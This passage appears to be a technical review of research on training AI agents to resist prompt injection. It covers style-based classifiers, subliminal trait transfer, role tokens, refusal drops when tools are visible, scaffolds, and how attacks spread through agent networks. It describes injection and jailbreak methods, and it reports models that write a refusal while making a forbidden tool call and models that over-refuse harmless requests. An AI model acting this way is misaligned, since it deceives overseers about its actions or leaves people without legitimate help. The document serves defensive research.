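In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to several models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek (chance is 20%), and 96.3% of the time among small Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models (chance is 25%).

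The researchers then altered the answers to find out where the differences lie, and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the answers | Five chat models | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text hidden | 73.1% | 77.7% |
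| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |

Most of the signal that identifies which model wrote an answer is in the choice of words, since shuffling them makes little difference. Paraphrasing changes many of the words, yet a classifier retrained on paraphrased answers can still easily identify the model, so models must also differ in the content of their answers. A classifier trained only on original answers might do worse on paraphrased ones. But a defender trained on paraphrased messages could learn whatever signal is left, as the retrained classifier does.

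These were answers to users, and agents' messages may be harder to tell apart because many are short. Accuracy rose with length up to about 256 tokens, though it was already about 50% with only the first token.

Models in the same family write more alike. A classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8% when it had to tell apart four sizes of Qwen2.5, so training messages from a second Qwen model add less variety than messages from a Llama model would. Style also passes from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

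An unfamiliar family may also resemble a familiar one. When trained without Grok's answers, the classifier attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A defender that had learned to distrust ChatGPT's style might therefore distrust an honest supplier that uses Grok.

There is good evidence that defences use superficial cues when those cues are useful in the training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on labelled prompt injections, which often come late in a prompt. Given prompts with two harmless exam questions each, a Llama model with one such defence, StruQ, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 4% of the second. The paper also tested five separate filters on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. All five rejected fewer prompts once those words were removed,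 and one filter's rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. The experiments didn't compare text by different authors, but the words a model family uses especially often are the same kind of cue.

### A guard trained on Claude's attacks

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is the most direct test of attacks from new families. It has 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. In each scenario, a user gives an agent a routine task, and an attacker plants text in something the agent will read. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes new attacks for each run and can revise them up to four times using a judge's feedback. The attacks' success rates ranged from 32.1% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are probably higher than for a random set of scenarios, because the benchmark includes only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku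 had at least partly worked.

They also trained a guard, a small classifier with 142 million parameters that reads each tool's output before the agent does and blocks it if it seems to contain an attack. The training data had 660 attacks, all written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 3,070 harmless outputs. They then tested the guard on attacks written by two models from other developers.

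| Author of the attacks | Detected | 95% confidence interval | Tool outputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 (training authors) | 99.2% | 97.7% to 100% | 133 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% | 81.4% to 89.6% | 269 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 83.3% to 95.6% | 90 |

Most of the guard's ability carried over to attacks written by other model families. It flagged none of 110 realistic harmless outputs and one of 404 synthetic ones, so it wasn't catching attacks simply by flagging everything. But it missed 39 attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and 9 by Gemini, and only one by the Claude models. The intervals for the new families are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every output were independent, even though all the attacks came from the same 96 scenarios.

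The samples also differ in the services and types of attack they cover. The Claude attacks came from four services that Dingeto and Leeney had kept out of training, while the others covered all 24 services, most of which were in the guard's training data. The Claude sample had a larger share of attacks that change where a message goes, which were the hardest to detect when the guard hadn't trained on them. Both differences should have made the Claude attacks harder to detect, so the drop in detection with a new author may be larger than the table shows. A matched test would give all the authors the same scenarios.

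Dingeto and Leeney think the guard recognizes the content of an attack, not the style of the model that wrote it. The high detection rates give this some support, but Dingeto and Leeney also say the guard relies on surface features that recur in the attacks, and another model family may use those features less often. When they left one type of attack out of training, the guard detected between 81.7% and 88.6% of that type, so detection fell about as much for a new model family as for a new type of attack.

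A guard's detection rate doesn't measure how often an agent would refuse. The guard only has to label text, while a defending agent has to ignore the attack and finish the user's task. An agent may resist an attack without recognizing it, or notice something suspicious and comply anyway. If the guard misses 14.5% of attacks, and agents are as vulnerable to those as to the rest, about 5% of all attacks would succeed with Sonnet 4.6 behind the guard and about 12% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference comes entirely from the agents, whose weights Dingeto and Leeney didn't change. Both figures would be too low if the attacks a guard misses are subtler than average, which they may be.

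### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Text can also pass on traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and then continues lists of numbers. A program keeps only answers that consist entirely of numbers in the required format. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on these numbers, without the instruction, and often begins to name owls as its favourite animal.

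Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose that the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J measures how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

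Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So imitating the teacher on any prompt, even a list of numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from a different base model, it has a different J and its weights differ from the teacher's in many other ways, so the result no longer holds.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measures how much a shared starting point matters. It compares small models trained under many settings with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student named the teacher's animal more often than every control did, and the typical size of the effect in those runs.

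| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base therefore isn't necessary, but transfer is much weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student didn't improve.

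The effect also depends on how the student trains. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to favour wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. They attributed the whole effect to low-rank adapters, which limit training to changing a model in only a few directions. Feng and colleagues agree that adapters matter but disagree that they explain the whole effect, because larger datasets and other ways of restricting the change also strengthened it. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% of the time when all its weights could change.

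A defender could pick up unwanted traits mainly from the replies it is trained to imitate. A hostile message from a model with the same base is normally context, not text the defender is trained to produce, so the argument about shared weights doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply if the developer trains on whole conversations or uses one set of weights to write both attacks and replies. It also applies if the defender's base model writes the example replies under an instruction such as "be suspicious of every supplier." Filtering out the openly suspicious replies might not remove the trait. None of these studies trained a defender, so they give developers a reason to check for unwanted traits but don't show that the traits will appear.

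Using another model family to write the replies isn't a complete solution. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that traits carried by ordinary text can pass between families and can survive paraphrasing by another model.

### One author or several, with the same amount of data

No published experiment seems to have compared defenders trained on attacks from one model family with defenders trained on the same number of attacks from several. Wang, Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they varied who wrote the replies rather than the attacks. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of replies to 10,000 prompts, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The table gives average attack success across the six models on 100 harmful requests. The two judges were GPT-4o and a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases.

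| Source of the better and worse replies | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the model being trained | 14% | 54% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Both from a pool of six small models | 28% | 63% |
| Better reply from GPT-4o, worse from the model being trained | 54% | 77% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own replies. By GPT-4o's ratings, this was true for all six models, though for three of them the next-best source was only two or three requests behind. By the refusal-phrase measure, replies from the pool of 11 models worked at least as well for all six. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because the refusal-phrase measure counts a safe answer as a failure if it lacks a stock phrase. Still, the advantage of using replies from a single model is less certain than the first column suggests.

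The last row is bad by both measures. GPT-4o wrote every better reply and the trained model wrote every worse one, so the model could tell them apart by style without learning anything about safety. Its training error fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers tried to repair a similar dataset, in which the better replies came from the original human-labelled data, but removing the obvious differences wasn't enough. Attack success was 51% before the repairs, 49% after they matched the replies' lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting and 53% after they matched relevance.

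Research on detecting AI-written text offers some support for training on messages from several models. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on one GPT model's essays often missed those of another, while a detector trained on essays from all the models recognized each of them well. *LLMTrace* (2025) left entire model families out of a varied training set, and the detector's score on the missing family fell by less than 1.5%. But recognizing AI-written text is a different task from recognizing harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied safety data helped guard models with some unfamiliar failures but not others.

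### A dataset in which style predicts the label

Suppose a developer collects 5,000 hostile and 5,000 harmless supplier messages. Qwen writes 4,500 of the hostile messages and 500 of the harmless ones, and Llama writes the rest. A defender that refused every message in Qwen's style, regardless of content, would be right 90% of the time.

A real defender would probably combine style with content. In this dataset, the odds that a message is hostile are 9 to 1 if Qwen wrote it and 1 to 9 if Llama did. An honest but slightly unusual offer might have content that is four times as common in harmless messages as in hostile ones. If content and style are otherwise unrelated, this content divides the odds that the offer is hostile by four. The defender would then estimate the probability that it is hostile at 69% in Qwen's style (odds of 9 to 4) and 3% in Llama's (odds of 1 to 36). The table also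 shows an attack with content four times as common in hostile messages as in harmless ones.

| Message | Estimated chance of hostility in Qwen's style | In Llama's style | In either style, if the data were balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest offer | 69% | 3% | 20% |
| Attack | 97% | 31% | 80% |

If the defender refuses whenever this chance is above 50%, it rejects the honest supplier that uses Qwen and accepts the attack from the supplier that uses Llama. A test on messages from the same collection would hardly reveal the problem, because only a tenth of those messages are harmless ones from Qwen or hostile ones from Llama.

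Paraphrasing alone wouldn't fix this. Suppose the defender could still tell which family wrote a paraphrased message 92% of the time, about the rate that Sun and colleagues found for four families. Of the messages it attributed to Qwen, 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 10%, or 83.6%, would be hostile. The defender would then give the honest offer in Qwen's style a 56% chance of being hostile, and would still refuse it. If each family wrote 2,500 hostile and 2,500 harmless messages, knowing which family wrote a message wouldn't help the defender predict its label, however recognizable the style.

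### Building a better dataset

The developer should give every family the same scenarios and list of harmful goals, and ask each for equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages. Some families will refuse to write certain attacks. If the developer only drops those attacks, that family's messages will be mostly harmless and its style will again predict the label. It is better to drop the matching harmless messages too, or to have the family rewrite another model's attacks. Giving the scarce messages more weight also restores the balance, but in the example each would count nine times as much as a common one, so 1,000 messages would carry half the total weight.

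Paraphrasing is still useful after balancing, because it puts the same request into several styles. A randomly chosen model family should rewrite each message, hostile or harmless, because paraphrasing only the attacks would make the paraphraser's style a sign of hostility. A judge should then check that each message has kept its meaning, since rewriting may make an attack harmless. The wrappers around messages should be balanced in the same way.

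The next step is to test whether a classifier can predict the label from style alone. One way is to hide the content words and keep the formatting, punctuation, message length and common words such as "the" and "of". The test messages should come from scenarios not used to train the classifier. With 1,000 test messages, half of them hostile, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between 47% and 53%. A score of 65% would mean that style still predicts the label. If a classifier trained on the full text doesn't do much better than chance, the labels may be wrong or the messages too vague to learn from.

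Swapping parts of examples can reveal shortcuts that ordinary tests miss. Dingeto and Leeney trained a version of their guard to read the user's request along with the tool's output, and it detected every held-out attack with no false alarms. When they paired harmless outputs with requests from the attack scenarios, the guard flagged 80% of them. When they paired attacks with requests from harmless scenarios, it detected only 60% of the attacks. The guard had partly learned to judge by which set of scenarios the request came from. Training on swapped pairs removed this shortcut, but the guard then ignored the request entirely.

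A developer can use a similar swap to test what a trained defender has learned. If it resists Qwen's attacks but not the same attacks reworded by Gemini, it has probably learned Qwen's style. If it resists the reworded attacks but fails against Gemini's own attacks reworded by Qwen, the cause is more likely unfamiliar tactics, and adding more paraphrases to the training data won't help much.

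## Message formats, role tokens and scaffolds

A defender can receive the same words from the same author in different formats, depending on the scaffold. Testing it with new partners in the training scaffold doesn't vary the format, so the test can't show how the defender will behave when the manufacturer moves it to new software.

### One request in three forms

Suppose a supplier's agent writes, "Please confirm the delivery date for order 318." The table shows what the defender receives, depending on how the scaffold passes the sentence on.

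| Form | What the defender receives | How it should treat the text |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The sentence between markers that open and close a user's turn | As an instruction |
| Tool output | The sentence between markers for a tool's turn, often inside a JSON record with the sender's name and the time | As information, never as an instruction |
| Peer agent's message | One of the two forms above, with a line such as "Message from the supplier's agent" in ordinary words | The role tokens don't settle this |

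After the existing messages, the template adds the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the defender continues from there. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) prints a Qwen prompt in which each turn consists of an opening marker, the role's name, the text and a closing marker. OpenAI's gpt-oss models put another marker between the role's name and the text, and they begin each reply in a channel reserved for private reasoning.

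The role tokens always come from the defender's model family. A Llama partner's message reaches a Qwen defender as ordinary text between Qwen's role tokens. A new partner family therefore doesn't introduce new role tokens, but a new scaffold can put the same text under a different role. The line that identifies the supplier's agent is also ordinary text, so anyone whose words reach the prompt could write a similar one.

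### How models tell who is speaking

Ye and colleagues measured how much role tokens affect a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes each token. They wrapped the same passages of web text in tokens for five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Then they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tokens.

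The researchers then applied the probe to 200 real conversations. When they placed users' messages under the tool role, the activations still resembled those for user messages, because the style of the text had more effect than its label. Across four open models, the probe gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role no more than 20%.

This confusion also predicts whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attempts in which the probe scored the command as least like a user's message succeeded 2% of the time, and those in which it scored the command as most like one succeeded 70% of the time. The surrounding text may also have influenced the agent in other ways.

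Models are similarly vulnerable to attacks that imitate their own reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% succeeded after another model rephrased the same arguments in a different style.

Passing suppliers' messages to a model as tool output offers limited protection, because the model might still give a user's authority to a new supplier's agent that writes like a person giving instructions.

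Passages registered less strongly as system text on the probe the further they were from the start of the prompt, and adding system tokens did not change this. A scaffold may therefore weaken its safety rules by putting several pages of instructions before them.

### Refusals that depend on the template

Some refusals depend on template details unrelated to the speaker. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that changing one character of the template could make chat models answer harmful requests. Developers often document their templates poorly, so a scaffold's author could accidentally introduce a small mismatch.

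*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests why such small changes can matter. Refusal training mostly altered the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply. If a reply begins with "I cannot", the rest is likely to be safe even when the model has had no safety training. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making these openings more likely. The tokens immediately before the reply strongly influence how it opens.

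These experiments used older models, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the finding raises a question about agents. A tool call normally begins with a tool's name or a formatting token, so a habit of starting replies with "I cannot" may not carry over to it.

### Refusal falls when tools are visible

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with harmful tasks from AgentHarm, one of the test sets that Wang and colleagues used for *AgentSafeEvo*. The task itself stayed the same in five settings:

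- **Chat:** The model has no tools and an ordinary assistant's system prompt.
- **Agent prompt:** The system prompt describes an autonomous agent with tools, but the scaffold provides none.
- **Tools visible:** The prompt lists seven general tools, such as email and money transfers, and the tools needed for the harmful task. The request asks for an answer in prose.
- **Tools encouraged:** This is the same, except that the system prompt also tells the model to use a tool whenever one would do the job.
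- **Told to act:** The request itself also tells the model to use the tools.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
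| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B) when models were told to act instead of reply in chat. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Making the tools visible, while still asking for prose, accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop, or 35% to 88% if the system prompt also encouraged tool use. Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict those in the other conditions. The two Qwen models refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to act, the larger one refused only slightly more than half as often as the smaller one.

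Some of the gap could come from differences in how the researchers measured refusal. A language model judged the chat replies, while a program checked whether models with tools called those needed for the harmful task. Models without tools might also decline only because they can't do the task, but they gave that as their only reason in at most 5.2% of chat replies to harmful requests.

The largest drop also needs qualifying, because Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 7.5% in a single exchange to 31.6% in a separate test where models worked on tasks over several turns. Most models refused about as often in both settings. Llama-3.1-8B also fully completed only 5.9% of the harmful tasks it attempted, compared with 59.4% for Gemma-4-31B.

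### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might refuse less often because the tools distract it from what makes a request harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded the activations x just before the model's first output token and calculated a harm score,

s = x · r, where r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

The two μ terms are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so s is high when the activations resemble those for harmful requests. The researchers calculated r from chats alone, then used it to score requests to models with tools. The activations still contained information about harm, since a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

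All eight models needed a higher harm score before they refused half of the time with tools than in chat. In chat, five of them had a threshold below the score of every harmful request in the test. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 2 in chat and above 6 with tools. If a request scores 4 in both settings, the model refuses it in chat but makes a tool call when it has tools. Refusal rates differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage points, among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores.

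With its low threshold in chat, gpt-oss-20b refused 53% of AgentHarm's harmless requests and cited harm as a reason. Making a defender as cautious with tools as it is in chat might therefore lead it to turn away honest suppliers.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, seem to disagree about the mechanism. In the five models they tested, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls when tools were available. In four of the models, what they call the refusal signal was weaker with tools. But they calculated it in nearly the same way as the harm score, from the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

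Rodríguez and colleagues also found that harm scores usually fell when tools were present. But the activations had moved about as far in randomly chosen directions, so the change wasn't specific to harm. Gupta and colleagues then restored the signal to its chat level. In most models this prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, usually by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal is therefore at most part of the explanation, and a higher threshold could also contribute.

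The difference between chat and tools may involve more than a different threshold. In the seven models that use all of their weights for every token, Rodríguez and colleagues found that partly different neurons contributed to the harm score in the two settings. Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each model, the researchers took 8 to 12 requests that it refused in both settings and ran an automated search for text that would make it comply. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search succeeded within 40 steps on every request with tools and on none in chat. Safety training in chat could therefore strengthen the mechanism used in chat and leave the one used with tools weak, though the researchers did not train the models in any of these experiments.

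### Written refusals and actual tool calls

A model can refuse in writing and carry out the action anyway. *Mind the GAP* found that when the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden tool call. Safety instructions reduced such cases across the study's six models but didn't eliminate them. Some of the calls may have been exploratory steps a model took before deciding to refuse.

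In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same mismatch with a tool that only fetches web pages. Seven open models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for harmful requests. Mistral-7B seldom used the tool for these requests, but 64.5% of its answers without it were harmful. An evaluator has to check both the defender's messages and its actions, because either one can look safe when the other isn't.

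### Scaffolds that changed little on average

A much larger experiment found that two common scaffolds hardly affected average safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy can then revise it. Map-reduce divides a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the results.

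Compared with direct answers, the average safety score fell by 0.8 points with ReAct, 0.8 with the critic and 7.3 with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as negligible.

These averages hide large differences between models. On a test of whether a model resists agreeing with a user's stated opinions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across five models rose by only 0.4 points.

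Much of map-reduce's effect came from a formatting accident. Most of the test questions were multiple choice, but the workers usually received their parts of a question without the answer options. Only the final call had both the options and the full question. Gringras reran 200 questions about social bias and common misconceptions, this time giving the workers the options.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
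|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. This only approximates the options' effect, because the new prompt also told workers to take the options into account. But it shows that a scaffold can lower a safety score by dropping part of the question, even if the model is no more prone to harmful behavior.

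The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras compared chains that made the same four calls but gave more or less urgent instructions to review answers for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model. The most aggressive lowered it by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Models more often answered that a passage didn't contain enough information, even when it did. A supplier-checking step with similarly forceful wording could make a defender reject ordinary offers.

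### Reconciling the two studies

Gringras mostly tested for bias, false beliefs, agreement with users and over-refusal. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items measured refusal of unsafe requests. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text, none of which could do any damage. Gringras describes these tests as proxies and doesn't extend the results to dangerous capabilities.

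The problem that Rodríguez and colleagues found could even raise scores on the refusal test, which combines 375 harmless requests, which a model should answer, with the 125 unsafe ones. If a scaffold makes a model refuse both kinds 10 percentage points less often, the score gains 7.5 points from the harmless requests and loses 2.5 from the unsafe ones, a net rise of 5 points. With map-reduce, scores similarly rose by 8.4 points on average, while Llama 4's refusal of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

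The studies agree where they overlap. Telling a model that it is an agent barely changed refusal in one, and wrapping it in a ReAct loop barely changed average scores in the other. The large drops appeared when a harmful task came with the tools to carry it out. The studies also used different models. Rodríguez and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters and turned off their private reasoning where they could. But size and capability probably don't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.2 complied with ten times as many harmful chemistry requests in one of Lee and colleagues' scientific scaffolds as it did on its own.

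A developer can't tell from Gringras's averages or the tool results alone whether a new scaffold is safe. A useful experiment would give a model the same harmful tasks in several scaffolds, with and without the relevant tools. In both studies the requests came from users, so they tested something narrower than transfer to unseen partners. A defender might refuse requests from a supplier's agent more readily, because that agent has less authority than a user, or the defender might confuse the two roles, as Ye and colleagues describe.

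### Training on varied wrappers

Ordinary refusal training would be the easiest remedy if it carried over to tool use. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and then measured their tool calls. In the three cases where a model could still use tools for harmless requests, it also called them less often for harmful ones. The researchers trained each version only once. Some unsafe calls remained, so training in chat helps but doesn't replace practice with tools.

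Developers can also vary the wrappers around training messages. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model trained this way. For each example, a program randomly picks one of several phrasings of the instructions and one of several layouts for the text, such as plain labels, bracketed names or no labels. This is meant to keep the guard from relying on one style of separator.

A defender's developer could do the same with the name of the messaging tool and the length of the system prompt. The results with tools suggest also making harmful and harmless requests equally likely to appear alongside powerful tools. Testing the defender on a wrapper kept out of training would show whether it had learned a general rule or just a longer list of formats.

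### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way on a clean prompt and on a wrapped version of it. For prompt injection, the clean prompt contains only the user's task, and the wrapped one adds an injected instruction. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly worded harmful request, and the wrapped one is a disguised version of the same request.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compare two ways to do this. Output-level training has the model reproduce its entire original answer to the clean prompt, including its private reasoning, when it receives the wrapped prompt. Activation-level training looks only at the tokens that end both prompts, typically about six template tokens just before the model starts to write. It minimizes

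Σ ‖h(wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where the sum is over the network's layers ℓ and the shared tokens t. The current model's activations are h, and those of the original, unchanged model are h₀. A similar term for ordinary prompts discourages changes to harmless behaviour. The method needs no example answers, and long private reasoning doesn't make it more expensive.

The researchers trained five reasoning models with each method. To test resistance to prompt injection, they then trained a small Qwen attacker against every defended model. Attack success was close to 100% before the defence, and activation-level training reduced it more than output-level training did in four of the five models. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded on 37.0% of test tasks after activation-level training and 57.4% after output-level training. The order was reversed on one of the fixed sets of attacks,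 with success rates of 29.6% after activation-level training and 4.4% after output-level training, so a developer who tested only with that set would have chosen the method that did worse against the trained attacker.

The 37.0% figure counts a task as lost if any of eight attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have worked about 6% of the time. The training injections came from fixed templates, so the Qwen attacker was new to the defenders. It also came from a different model family than gpt-oss-20b. This is some evidence of transfer to an unseen attacker, though the attacker was very small, at 1.5 billion parameters.

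Neither version of the method withstood the injection attacker on Gemma-4-E4B. On Phi-4-reasoning, output-level training was more robust, but the model became much worse at its ordinary tasks. Results for jailbreaks were better. After activation-level training, the learning attacker's success rate fell from nearly 100% to almost zero in three of the five models. However, that attacker was a Qwen model, and Qwen had also written some of the training jailbreaks.

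In another experiment, the researchers replaced each trained model's private reasoning with that of an undefended model that had decided to comply. Models with output-level training often complied too, while those with activation-level training still refused. This suggests that the decision to refuse forms at the template tokens before the reasoning begins.

All of these tests used single exchanges without tools and kept the tokens at the end of the prompt the same from training to testing. The defence could fail after a tool's output, where some of those tokens would be different. Nobody has tested this, so a developer should include both kinds of ending in the training pairs.

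Consistency training might also address the drop in refusal directly. A developer could use a harmful request without tools as the clean prompt and the same request with tools visible as the wrapped one, which would train the model to be as cautious with tools as it is without them. For harmless requests, both prompts would need to include tools, because otherwise the defender could learn to act as if it had none. If the original model complies with a plainly harmful request in chat, the training would make it comply more consistently, so developers should first remove pairs where the clean response is wrong.

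## Communication topologies

Changing who can write to whom changes what a defender reads, even if the models, tasks and message format stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer puts a broker's agent between its buying agent and the suppliers. The buying agent then reads the broker's summary of each offer instead of the offer itself, and the summary may leave out the one detail that looked suspicious. A defender trained only on direct offers has had no practice judging offers from summaries.

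### What each agent can see

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a topology as a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i sends its responses to agent j and 0 otherwise. In every round, each agent reads the original task, its own previous response, and the latest response from each agent that sends to it. The table shows whose messages an agent reads in four common topologies.

| Topology | Whose messages an agent reads | What it can miss |
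|---|---|---|
| Chain | Only the previous agent's | Anything that earlier agents dropped or reworded |
| Star | The central agent reads everyone's, and the others read only the central agent's | For outer agents, one another's work |
| Tree | Its manager's and its subordinates' | Work in other branches |
| Complete graph | Everyone's | Nothing, though its prompt may become very long |

Experiments with the same topology can differ in how much of the task each agent sees. In *NetSafe*, every agent sees the whole question in every topology. In other experiments, the central agent of a star gives each outer agent one small step without explaining its purpose. An outer agent might then carry out part of a harmful plan that it would have refused if it had seen the whole plan.

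### How an unsafe message spreads

Suppose agent A sends an unsafe message. The first time an unsafe agent writes to a given safe agent, the safe agent becomes unsafe with probability p and, if it does, passes the message on. Later messages over the same link have no effect.

With three agents in a chain, A can reach C only through B, so C becomes unsafe with probability p². In a complete graph, A can also reach C directly. If that fails, which has probability 1 − p, the message may still arrive through B. The probability is therefore

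p + (1 − p)p².

If p is 50%, C becomes unsafe 25% of the time in the chain and 62.5% of the time in the complete graph. If p is 10%, the figures are 1% and 10.9%.

The difference is larger with five agents. The table gives the average probability that one of the other four agents becomes unsafe.

| p | Chain, starting at one end | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 85% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 13% |

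So a defender can look much less safe in a new topology even if it handles each message as well as before. If p stays at 10%, moving five copies of the defender from a chain to a complete graph makes nearly five times as many of them unsafe.

The spread also depends on which agent is unsafe at the start. In a five-agent star with p at 50%, an unsafe central agent reaches each of the others half the time. An unsafe outer agent reaches the centre half the time and each of the other outer agents a quarter of the time, for an average of 31%.

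The calculation leaves out honest messages. In a complete graph of five agents with one attacker, each defender also hears from three honest agents, who may correct the attacker. In a chain, the agent after the attacker hears only from the attacker. A complete graph therefore spreads both attacks and corrections, and experiments are needed to determine which has the larger effect.

### One dishonest agent among six

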